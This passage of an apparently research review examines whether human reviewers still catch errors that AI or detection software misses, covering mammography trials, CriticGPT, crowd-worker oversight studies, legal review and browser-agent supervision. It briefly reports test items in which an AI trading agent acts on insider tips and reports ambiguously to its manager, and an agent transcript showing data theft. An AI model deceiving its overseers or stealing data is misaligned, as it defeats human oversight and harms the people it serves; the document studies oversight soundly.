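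Loss of skill would take longer to appear. In 1983 Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in industrial control, which Alberdi and colleagues summarise in their handbook chapter. Automation leaves operators to monitor the process and step in during emergencies, but deprives them of the hands-on practice they need to do so. If the assistant finds every unclosed file and faulty loop, an engineer gets less practice at tracing what code does, and may eventually become worse at finding the double charge too. This argument does not establish how fast reviewers would lose their skills.

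### Which errors each explanation puts at risk

| Explanation | Unflagged errors, with flags elsewhere in the work | Unflagged errors, with no flags in the work | Flagged errors | Errors in later work without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags draw attention away | Fewer found | Little change | More found | Little change |
| Search stops after a find | Fewer found | Little change | More found | Little change |
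| A missing flag counts as evidence | Fewer found | Fewer found | More found | Little change |
| Reviewers dismiss what they notice | Fewer found | Fewer found | More found | Little change |
| Reviewers check less to save time | Fewer found | Fewer found | More found | Little change |
| Flags use up time | Fewer found | Fewer found if time runs short | Fewer found if many flags are false | Little change |
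| Skill fades | Fewer found | Fewer found | More found, but more correct flags dismissed | Fewer found |

The first five explanations predict that reviewers will do worse only on errors the assistant does not flag. Overload can also make them miss flagged errors. If reviewers have lost skill, they should get worse at finding errors in general, and this should continue when the assistant is switched off.

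The student pilots probably just looked at the gauges less often. They may have trusted the lack of an announcement, wanted to save effort, or been busy with the joystick and the aid's messages. Other explanations are less likely. The aid did not announce the six critical events, so a mark elsewhere or an earlier find is unlikely to have caused most of the misses. The flights lasted little more than an hour in total, which is too short to lose a skill. The students are also unlikely to have seen a gauge in the red and dismissed it, because it is hard to mistake for anything else.

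In code review, engineers may miss unflagged errors because they trust that a missing flag means the code is fine, because they dismiss problems they notice, or because they are saving effort. All three would lower catch rates in the same way, so a researcher would also need to record where engineers look and what they suspect before they give a verdict. If assisted engineers note the retry as a possible problem as often as unassisted ones but approve it more often, they are dismissing what they notice. If they seldom open the payment code, the researcher could vary how long it takes to check, which would help show whether they are saving effort.

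## What has medical image reading shown about unflagged findings?

Medical imaging has the most direct evidence on whether people find what their software misses. A biopsy or a clear result at the next screening usually settles whether a patient had cancer, so researchers can use the four-cell design with natural errors instead of planted ones. Detection software is also old by AI standards. US regulators approved the ImageChecker, the tool used in the British breast-screening trial, in 1998.

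### Thirty cancers, with and without the tool

In the British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without the ImageChecker, and its marks made no significant difference to their average accuracy. For their reliability model, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) needed to know how often readers fail when the tool fails. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, 20 readers examined a new set of 60 cases with the tool's output, and 19 others later examined the same set without it. Thirty of the cases were cancers. The tool had marked 10 of these correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and left 9 unmarked.

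The readers with the tool were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 68% for the readers without it and 76% when readers used the tool in the trial.

| Type of case | Recalled without the tool | Recalled with the tool | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% | −9 |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% | −13 |
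| Cancer, unmarked | 46% | 21% | −25 |
| Healthy, wrongly marked | 13% | 8% | −5 |
| Healthy, unmarked | 12% | 6% | −6 |

People and the software tended to have difficulty with the same cancers. Readers who never saw the tool's marks recalled 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly but only 46% of those it had left unmarked. Across all 20 cancers that the tool missed, the conditional catch rate was 57% for these readers and 39% for readers who saw the tool's output.

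The larger fall on unmarked cancers, 25 points against 9 on correctly marked ones, suggests that the lack of a mark misled readers. But Alberdi and colleagues planned the second experiment only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers with the tool also recalled fewer patients of every kind, including those whose cancers the tool had marked correctly.

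Comparing odds helps here because a rate that starts at 12% has little room to fall. The odds of a recall with the tool were 0.47 times those without it, both for correctly marked cancers and for unmarked healthy women. The ratio was 0.58 for wrongly marked cases, whether or not the woman had cancer, and lowest for unmarked cancers, at 0.31. Readers' greater reluctance to recall anyone could therefore explain much of the loss, but it may not explain all of it.

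Even that remainder depends on the six probably invisible cancers, four of which the tool had left unmarked. With these six excluded, readers recalled 54% of unmarked cancers without the tool and 33% with it. The difference is still statistically significant, but the odds ratio is now 0.42, close to the 0.47 for correctly marked cancers. But the exclusion may have been too strict, because the published percentages imply that readers without the tool recalled these six patients about 45% of the time, far more often than they recalled healthy women. Some readers may have recalled them for reasons other than seeing a cancer, since most of the six sets of films were of poor quality.

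The tool may have caused this reluctance. In the original trial, the same people read every case with and without the tool's output. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman without the output moved closer to "no recall" when they had it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of marks reassured these readers. However, the researchers found no such systematic shift for women with cancer, so the trial supports only part of the explanation.

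Few readers seem to have noticed how badly the tool was doing. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, about twice the share it usually missed in the trial. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### Seeing less or recalling less?

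A newer experiment avoids the problem of comparing different groups of people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts, with a gap between sessions. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them.

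This is the clearest evidence of induced dependence in breast screening, because a difference between two groups of readers cannot explain it. The readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which suggests that the AI affected how they searched as well as how willing they were to recall patients. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

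A larger Swedish experiment shows how much an AI can change radiologists' willingness to recall women for further tests. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without. Three radiologists followed the full Swedish procedure of two readings and a consensus discussion, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it.

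| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled | 307 of 379 (81%) | 284 of 379 (75%) |
| Healthy women cleared | 255 of 379 (67%) | 326 of 379 (86%) |
| Mean reading time per case | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had previously missed. In individual readings, they dropped a suspicion 168 times and added one only six times. They were right to drop it in 111 cases, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. They were most likely to drop a suspicion when it was mild or when the sign was subtle, such as a distortion in the tissue.

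The AI alone missed 118 of the cancers. The radiologists using it missed 95, so they must have caught at least 23 of those 118 and were not just copying its verdicts. Compared with reading without the AI, they cleared 71 more healthy women and missed a net 23 more cancers, which made them better overall at telling the two groups apart. Without the AI, they had recalled a third of the healthy women, far more than in ordinary screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues interpret the change as a shift towards the AI's threshold, which an earlier study had set to match radiologists in routine work.

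Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The readings with AI always came second, so practice or what the readers had learned about the set could explain some of the change. The researchers also did not sort the 39 lost cancers by whether the AI had flagged them, so some may have been lost despite a correct flag.

### Which readers lose most

An average effect of zero can hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the British trial to look for this. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They measured a reader's ability by how well she separated sick from healthy patients without it:

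ability = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy patients recalled

A perfect reader would score 1, and one who recalled people at random would score 0. Actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted a statistical model for each condition to estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The difference between the two estimates was the effect of the tool.

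With the tool, the 44 less able readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or roughly 32 additional correct recalls. The six most able readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), a loss of roughly 13 correct recalls. This fits the argument that a tool can only make people miss errors they would otherwise have caught, since without it the six most able readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers.

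The result needs confirmation, because the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing where the effects appeared. They also used the same unassisted results to select the six best readers and to set the baseline. If some of the six had just been lucky, their scores would have fallen the next time with or without a tool. Povyakalo and colleagues think this mattered little, because readers' ability scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they caught. But if the six had fallen all the way back to the others' 29%, that alone would account for 11 of the 14.5 points.

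The analysis also doesn't firmly tie the loss to missing marks. The effect on the most skilled readers was not statistically significant for the cancers the tool had marked correctly or for those it had not, taken separately. It was significant for cancers that routine screening had originally missed, where these readers lost 12 points.

### Wrong marks and missing marks

In hospital images, the cancers that software misses tend to be hard for people to spot too. Laboratory experiments can remove this overlap because the experimenter decides which cancers the "tool" will miss. In Kunar's experiments, students with no medical training searched 1,000 mammograms per session, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had added with editing software. Of these cancers, 60 had a red box around them, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. The unboxed cancers should have been no harder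 to see than the rest.

Earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues included a condition with no boxes. People missed more cancers than in that condition both when the box was in the wrong place and when it was missing. This is induced dependence without any shared difficulty. In the later experiments, however, only 20 of the 695 images without a box (2.9%) contained a cancer, compared with 10% of all images. An observer who had worked this out would have good reason to search unboxed images less carefully.

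Kunar tested two timings for the boxes. In one version, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, people first searched and answered without boxes, then saw the image again with any boxes added and gave a final answer. Searching first cut misses from 29% to 21% overall. It helped when the box was in the wrong place, but made no clear difference when there was no box.

The likely reason is that a wrong box pulls attention away from the cancer, and a first search without boxes prevents this. When no box appears, the image looks the same the second time, so nothing prompts people to correct a poor first search. People spent about 1.3 seconds on their first look and half a second on the second. Kunar also cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people who expected marks to appear later covered less of the image on their first look than people who expected none. If radiologists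 do the same, telling them to read the films first, as in the British experiments, does not guarantee that they will read them as they would without assistance.

People may miss more cancers when software labels an image clear than when it shows no message. In the four experiments of *The message matters*, 152 people searched for rare cancers with the help of software that showed text messages beside the image. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent". People missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger.

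None of the four experiments tested people reading images without software, so they cannot show whether the absence of a flag itself did any harm. One experiment had the opposite result, with people missing more of the cancers that the software had flagged as likely. The comparison still matters for code review, where some assistants leave no comment when they detect no problems and others post an approval.

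Wrong advice from an AI is a separate problem from findings it fails to mention, although discussions of automation bias often combine them. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When this rating was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Every image came with a rating, so these were commission errors. The experiment shows that radiologists can follow bad advice, but it provides little evidence about findings that an AI leaves unmentioned.

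### When every recorded finding has a flag

In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a pill containing a camera that films the small intestine. A doctor then searches thousands of images for bleeding, ulcers and other lesions, a long and monotonous task that suits AI assistance. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026) used 249 recordings to test an AI that draws boxes around possible lesions. Two experienced endoscopists each read about half of the recordings with the boxes and the other half without them, so every recording was read once with the boxes and once without.

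The assisted readings found 1,532 of 1,550 lesions (98.8%), while the conventional readings found 1,339 (86.4%). The assisted readings were also faster, averaging 13.7 minutes instead of 17.9. But although the endoscopists looked through the entire video in every assisted reading, they recorded only lesions that the AI had marked with a box.

This could mean that they stopped searching outside the boxes, or that there was almost nothing left to find there. The researchers set the AI to flag anything remotely suspicious, so any lesion it still missed would have been unusual. It drew about 1,470 boxes per recording, 63% of which matched no confirmed lesion. The assisted readings missed only 18 known lesions, some of which the AI may have boxed and the endoscopist dismissed. The conditional catch rate is therefore zero, but it is based on at most 18 known lesions.

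The true number of missed lesions is uncertain because of how lesions were identified. Miyazono and colleagues accepted any finding that appeared in both readings of a recording, and a third endoscopist settled the disagreements. A lesion recorded in neither reading was never counted, so all 18 lesions missed in the assisted readings were necessarily found in the conventional ones. The conventional readings therefore can't serve as a baseline for what people catch on their own.

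The overlap between the two readings gives a rough estimate of how many lesions both missed. Both readings found 1,321 lesions, so the capture–recapture formula gives a total of about 1,553, only three more than the study counted. But that estimate is too low if the same lesions are hard to find with or without AI. There is reason to think they are, because the lesions missed in assisted readings often lay behind bubbles or debris, or at the edge of the picture, where a person without AI would also have trouble seeing them.

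The benefit of the AI is still large and probably real, since the conventional readings missed 211 lesions that the assisted ones found.

### When readers overrule the AI

Not every study finds that people defer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women. Each saw boxes drawn by a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI, and could accept them, dismiss them or add more. The researchers randomly assigned the source of the boxes and whether the second reader was told what it was.

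The second readers were more critical of the AI than of their colleagues. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Telling second readers who had made the first reading also raised the share of errors in the first reading that they corrected, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

This is evidence against a general tendency to believe machines, but it is weaker evidence about unflagged cancers. The advantage came mainly from false alarms, where a box shows the second reader what to check. Across AI and human first readings combined, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). The same four radiologists did no unassisted reading, so it is unclear whether they would have found more of the missed cancers without the boxes.

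The second readers' scepticism also led them to dismiss cancers that the AI had correctly boxed. This happened in 13 readings, and never with boxes from a human first reader. The AI found 83.6% of the cancers and the human first readers found 84.3%. After the second reading, the share found was 85.2% where the AI had read first and 90.7% where a radiologist had. The 13 dismissals are enough to explain this difference.

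*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) found the same problem in a much larger set of cases. The researchers replaced the second human reader with an AI for the records of 50,000 women from two British screening centres, and 22 readers then settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. Overall accuracy was no worse than with two human readers, within the margin the study allowed. The arbiters overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its correct recalls of women whose cancers were found only later. Because the AI had flagged these cancers, they are not joint misses. Better detection would not prevent such errors unless the AI also gave people better reasons to believe it.

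### Cancers that appear between screenings

All of these experiments took place outside routine care, usually with far more cancers than a screening clinic sees. In practice, the nearest measure of what the reader and the AI both miss is the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. This measure is rough because it includes cancers that were hidden on the screening images or had not yet grown, along with those that were visible but led to no recall. It also leaves out missed cancers that grow slowly enough to go unnoticed until the next screening.

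The ImageChecker also missed many interval cancers that human screeners had missed. The British trial included 20 that a panel of radiologists had judged, in hindsight, to be visible on the original films. The tool marked only 9 of these, compared with 36 of 40 cancers that routine screening had caught. Across these 60 cancers, the correlation (phi) between the tool's misses and the original screeners' misses is about 0.49, but this value depends on the mix of cancers, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

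A modern system shows a similar pattern. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past British screening examinations, whose original readers had not used it. The AI detected 54% of all the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader. But it detected only 25% of the interval cancers, which two human readers had let through. Some of these were not yet visible at screening, so the figure understates how well the AI would do on cancers that readers overlooked.

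The types of cancer that people and AI miss overlap. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) compared cancers that only one of the two had missed. Masses made up about 41% of the misses on both sides. People missed relatively more calcifications, and more of their misses were very visible in retrospect (26% compared with 17% for the AI), which fits the idea that AI is good at catching human lapses of attention. Because the types overlap, a radiologist could not target the AI's weak spots just by looking harder for one type of lesion.

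The strongest field evidence on outcomes comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted examinations by risk, and most of them then needed only one radiologist, which cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez gives the results:

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
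| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers did not rise in the AI group, even with far fewer human readings. They should have risen if radiologists in that group had largely stopped looking for themselves and the AI had not made up for it. The ratio between the two groups' rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial rules out a large increase but not a modest one.

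The improvement in the last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks, because AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, and finding them earlier may help the patient. Others might never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

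MASAI's totals also don't show how often radiologists caught what the AI missed, because a good enough AI lowers the number of interval cancers even if radiologists catch fewer of its misses than they would alone. The radiologists could be searching as carefully as ever or could have come to depend on the AI, and MASAI's result would fit either case. To find out which, researchers would have to sort the interval cancers by whether the AI had flagged them, then compare the unflagged ones with what similar radiologists find without it.

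## Do people who check AI outputs with AI help still catch the assistant's mistakes?

People who check an AI model's outputs often have no definitive way to find out whether they judged them correctly, so researchers who study this kind of checking have to plant errors or use questions with known answers.

### Critics that comment on AI answers

Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI describe one of the earliest experiments on AI-assisted evaluation in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to write critiques of short summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws that they would otherwise have missed. The experiment did not show whether people still found the flaws that the critiques left out.

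McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, training CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. To know where the errors were, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had found it in review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs harder for both people and critics to find.

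Contractors from the same pool then reviewed code with inserted bugs, alone or starting from a draft critique by CriticGPT that they could edit. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. Contractors who started from its draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, and their critiques contained fewer invented problems.

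The people in these teams therefore seem to have contributed mainly by deleting false comments, which is useful but doesn't catch errors the critic missed. A reviewer who accepts every correct flag and finds nothing else catches as many errors as her assistant, so we would expect teams to match the critic if people added few finds of their own.

Contractors could also have reached the same total by deleting five correct comments and finding five other bugs. However, McAleese and colleagues report that contractors often kept or removed comments and less often added new ones, so they are unlikely to have found many other bugs.

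None of this shows that CriticGPT made the contractors worse at finding bugs. They caught relatively few inserted bugs on their own, so they may have had little to add. McAleese and colleagues attribute the low catch rate mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge (for example, about a particular Python library), and last to the difficulty of the bugs. A contractor who doesn't know the library will miss the bug with or without a critic.

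CriticGPT found errors that people had overlooked. It reviewed a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the contractors with critiques looked only at answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Any errors that both CriticGPT and the first contractor missed would be in the answers they didn't look at.

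### The same questions with and without help

Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on assisted checking of AI outputs. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 items with known answers, drawn from eight datasets. For some items, workers judged whether an AI's message to its manager was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others were factual questions, logic puzzles, or pairs of chatbot replies from which workers had to pick the one a user had preferred.

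Three people rated each item without assistance, three with candidate answers and three with delegated subtasks. The most common answer in each group counted as its verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The raters saw them in random order and did not know which one the model had ranked most likely. For the delegated subtasks, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in and left the others to the rater.

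Both models also answered all the items by themselves, which made it possible to sort the items by whether the model was right. The results then fit the four-cell design. (The percentages for items the models got right follow from the published totals.)

| Committees' accuracy | Items Sonnet got right | Items Sonnet got wrong | Items Gemini got right | Items Gemini got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
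| Unassisted | 76% | 36.7% | 78% | 36.2% |
| With that model's help | 84% | 20.6% | 89% | 21.8% |

The same questions tended to be hard for both people and Sonnet. In the unassisted row, people who had seen no AI output were right about three-quarters of the time when Sonnet was right, but only about a third of the time when it was wrong. With AI help, committees made about two-fifths fewer corrections than they would have without it. But they did better where the models were right, by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks.

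These changes nearly cancel out in the averages. Per 1,000 items, committees with candidate answers lost about 56 correct verdicts where Sonnet was wrong and gained about 48 where it was right, so their overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. Committees with subtasks lost about 53 and gained about 73, so their accuracy rose to 64.5%.

The pattern also appears without voting. When Shi and colleagues averaged over individual raters, giving each dataset equal weight, accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers and by 10.8 points with subtasks.

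The lost corrections matter because unassisted people could correct many of Sonnet's errors. They were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with Sonnet's 65.3%. People's errors were less correlated with the models' errors (phi = 0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (phi = 0.60). On seven of the eight datasets, human committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

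Some of these corrections were the kind that oversight is meant to provide. Among household instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people would have accepted. With assistance, committees let through more of the detailed unsafe plans. The share rose from 10.3% without assistance to 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with subtasks.

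An alternative is to keep the unassisted judgements and let a program choose between the person and the model. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations of such a system, including some with assisted raters. On average, even the best rule for each configuration scored 0.3 points below the person or the model, whichever was better. Some human corrections were useful, but the program could not reliably separate them from human mistakes.

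### What the raters did with the help

One item shows how a person can give up a correct judgement. An AI trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips, then tells its manager about the tips and says it did not act on them directly but considered the possibility. The answer key classes this message as not deceptive because it discloses the tips, and all three unassisted raters agreed with the key. Sonnet's candidate answers included both "yes" (deceptive) and "no" (not deceptive). All three raters who saw them chose "yes", with less confidence than the unassisted raters had in "no".

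Offering alternatives therefore did not help much. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the correct one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% of the time on the chatbot replies. Choosing randomly between two candidates would have been much more accurate. Since the raters could not see the ranking, the rationales may have swayed them, or the same features of the item may have misled both them and the model.

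The subtasks were meant to give people the parts the model was unsure about. On the largest dataset, which contained questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions it left nothing for the person to answer, so raters were mostly reviewing a chain of answers the model had already completed.

Inattention doesn't explain every failure. In one comparison of chatbot replies, Gemini broke the choice into smaller questions whose answers nearly all favoured the same reply. The raters spent between 57 and 347 seconds on it, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for unassisted raters, and all three chose the wrong reply. (The answer key records what the original user preferred, and the raters did not see the earlier conversation, so "wrong" is a little harsh here.)

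Assisted raters can go wrong even when the model's answer is right. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the assisted raters saw only its subtasks, which it had generated separately for each of them. Each rater relied on a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director. Of the three unassisted raters, one found the right director and two named wrong ones.

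### How much weight the figures can bear

Shi and colleagues describe their results as comparisons between conditions, not as proven effects of assistance. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. The groups also differed in how many ratings each person did. Only 11 people rated the 640 robot items without assistance, doing about 175 ratings each between them, while 43 people did the same total number of ratings with subtasks, about 45 each.

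The assisted committees did worse than the unassisted raters where the models were wrong and better where the models were right, which is hard to explain unless the assisted raters were following the models. Both assisted conditions are compared with the same unassisted raters, so an unusually good unassisted group would exaggerate both losses. But that difference in ability should also make the assisted committees look worse where the models were right.

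A larger problem is that the researchers sorted items by the model's standalone answer, not by the advice each rater saw. On the factual and cultural datasets, which make up 39% of the items, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. Candidate answers lowered accuracy on the factual dataset by 26.3 points, probably in part because the advice was worse than the standalone answers. The 20.6% therefore doesn't measure how often people rejected wrong advice. Some people will have seen correct advice on items that the standalone model got wrong, so the true rate could be even lower.

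Errors in the answer key can make over-reliance on the model look more common than it is. In one transcript of an AI agent, the key implied that the model was wrong to call the agent's behaviour suspicious, but when the researchers read the transcript, they found the data theft the model had described. Raters who agreed with the model on such an item seem to have relied on it too much, even though they were right.

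It is also unclear how far the results extend to other reviewers and assistants. The raters were crowd workers, not specialists. Shi and colleagues excluded datasets on which their screening model scored 70% or higher, because they needed items that both people and models get wrong. A reviewer whose assistant is right 95% of the time would see far fewer errors and might trust it more. Each kind of help came from a different model, so the data can't show whether candidate answers or subtasks are the safer design.

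### Law students and debt cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised experiment with trained reviewers, using debt cases in Los Angeles. In a default judgment, a court rules for the creditor because the debtor never responded. Staff still have to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, such as proof of the last payment and a filing date within the time limit. They have about four minutes per case, and the files average 55 pages.

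The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages behind its verdict, with links to the original pages. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

Across seven requirements, students were right an average of 88% of the time alone and 94% with the assistant. With it, they also worked about a quarter faster. The assistant alone was right 93% of the time. Assisted students beat it on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three percentage points, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that this advantage was more than chance.

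The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But where the assistant was wrong, they still tended to answer fewer items correctly than unassisted students did, so they relied on it too much in some cases. The study by Shi and colleagues also found a loss, but here it was small.

This doesn't show that the students would find defects that an assistant had missed. The assistant's published accuracy implies roughly 100 wrong recommendations out of 1,428. Some of these were false alarms, including all the mistakes on two requirements for which no case had a defect. A student can dismiss a false alarm by reading the passage it refers to.

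There were only 89 real defects across all the requirements, too few for firm conclusions about any single requirement. Assisted students caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the creditor asked the court for more than the original complaint had claimed, while unassisted students caught 11. For problems with the debtor's address, assisted students caught 12 of 19 and unassisted students caught 13.

### Why the law students did better

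| | Shi and colleagues | Worledge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Crowd workers | Law students with task training |
| Work | Eight datasets, many with judgement calls | A checklist of legal requirements |
| What the assistant showed | Answers with rationales, or pre-filled subtasks | Verdicts with quotes from the files |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 63% to 65% | 93% |
| Accuracy of people alone | 62.5% (committees of three) | 88% (individuals) |
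| Assignment to conditions | Not shown to be random | Random |

The most plausible explanation is that some advice is easier to check than other advice. If the assistant gives the wrong date for a debtor's last payment, a student can open the page and see the right one. Raters deciding whether the trading agent was being deceptive already had the whole message on their screens, so they had nothing further to look up. Sonnet's rationale was just another opinion about the same words.

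Expertise probably mattered too. The law students could judge most requirements correctly on their own, so they could more easily recognise a wrong recommendation. The checklist may also have helped by making them answer every part of every requirement themselves, including those the assistant had passed.

The assistant's accuracy is less likely to explain the difference. After several months, people might become less careful with an assistant that is right 93% of the time than with one that is right 65% of the time, but the law students used theirs for only a few hours.

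The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference was decisive. Giving some law students the same verdicts without the quotes would test whether checkability matters. In experiments at Google DeepMind, fact-checkers relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict, which is some evidence that it does.

But evidence only helps against some kinds of mistake. Readers can catch a misread date by checking the quote, but the quote won't lead them to a contradictory document on page 48 that the assistant never cited.

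### A better view of what an agent did

AI agents that use a web browser leave long records, and a person checking the result has to find the one bad step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display of these records would help. Its three studies, with 12 people each, used Magentic-UI, a system in which a person supervises an agent working in a browser.

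In the opening study, participants supervised the agent as it ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes and compared prices at an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed aquarium tasks ended with a wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent estimated the price for a child when it could not find it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants identified wrong results 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so these figures are only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

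For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the matching screenshots and text. Each participant judged some tasks with this display and others with the standard record. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Standard record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Mean time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
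| Mean confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is 2 of 48 judgements. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display therefore did not help them catch more of the agent's errors, although it made them faster and more confident. With so few participants, the size of the change in confidence is very uncertain.

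The display's design helps explain this. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record described as complete, even if the agent had not completed it. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand and deliberately followed this rule, because an automatic system would have had only the record to work from. The display made the agent's account easier to read but did not check it independently.

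### Code review

In the experiments with crowd workers, law students and browser agents, people had to decide whether a specific answer or verdict was right. A code-review assistant comments on only a few lines, so when it misses a bug, the reviewer has no wrong statement to doubt. No controlled study of AI-assisted code review seems to report separate catch rates for bugs the assistant flagged and bugs it missed.

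The experiment by Tufano and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from those reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. In one serious bug that ChatGPT missed, a function that converts numbers to other formats used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

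These totals suggest that the assisted developers missed some issues they would have found without help. Suppose there are 100 planted issues, ChatGPT flags 42 of them, and each group finds 50. If the assisted developers accept all 42, they find only 8 of the other 58, or 14%. Unassisted developers would find as few of those 58 only if they found all 42 flagged issues themselves, which is unlikely for people who find half of the issues overall. If they found 30 of the 42, they must have found 20 of the other 58, or 34%.

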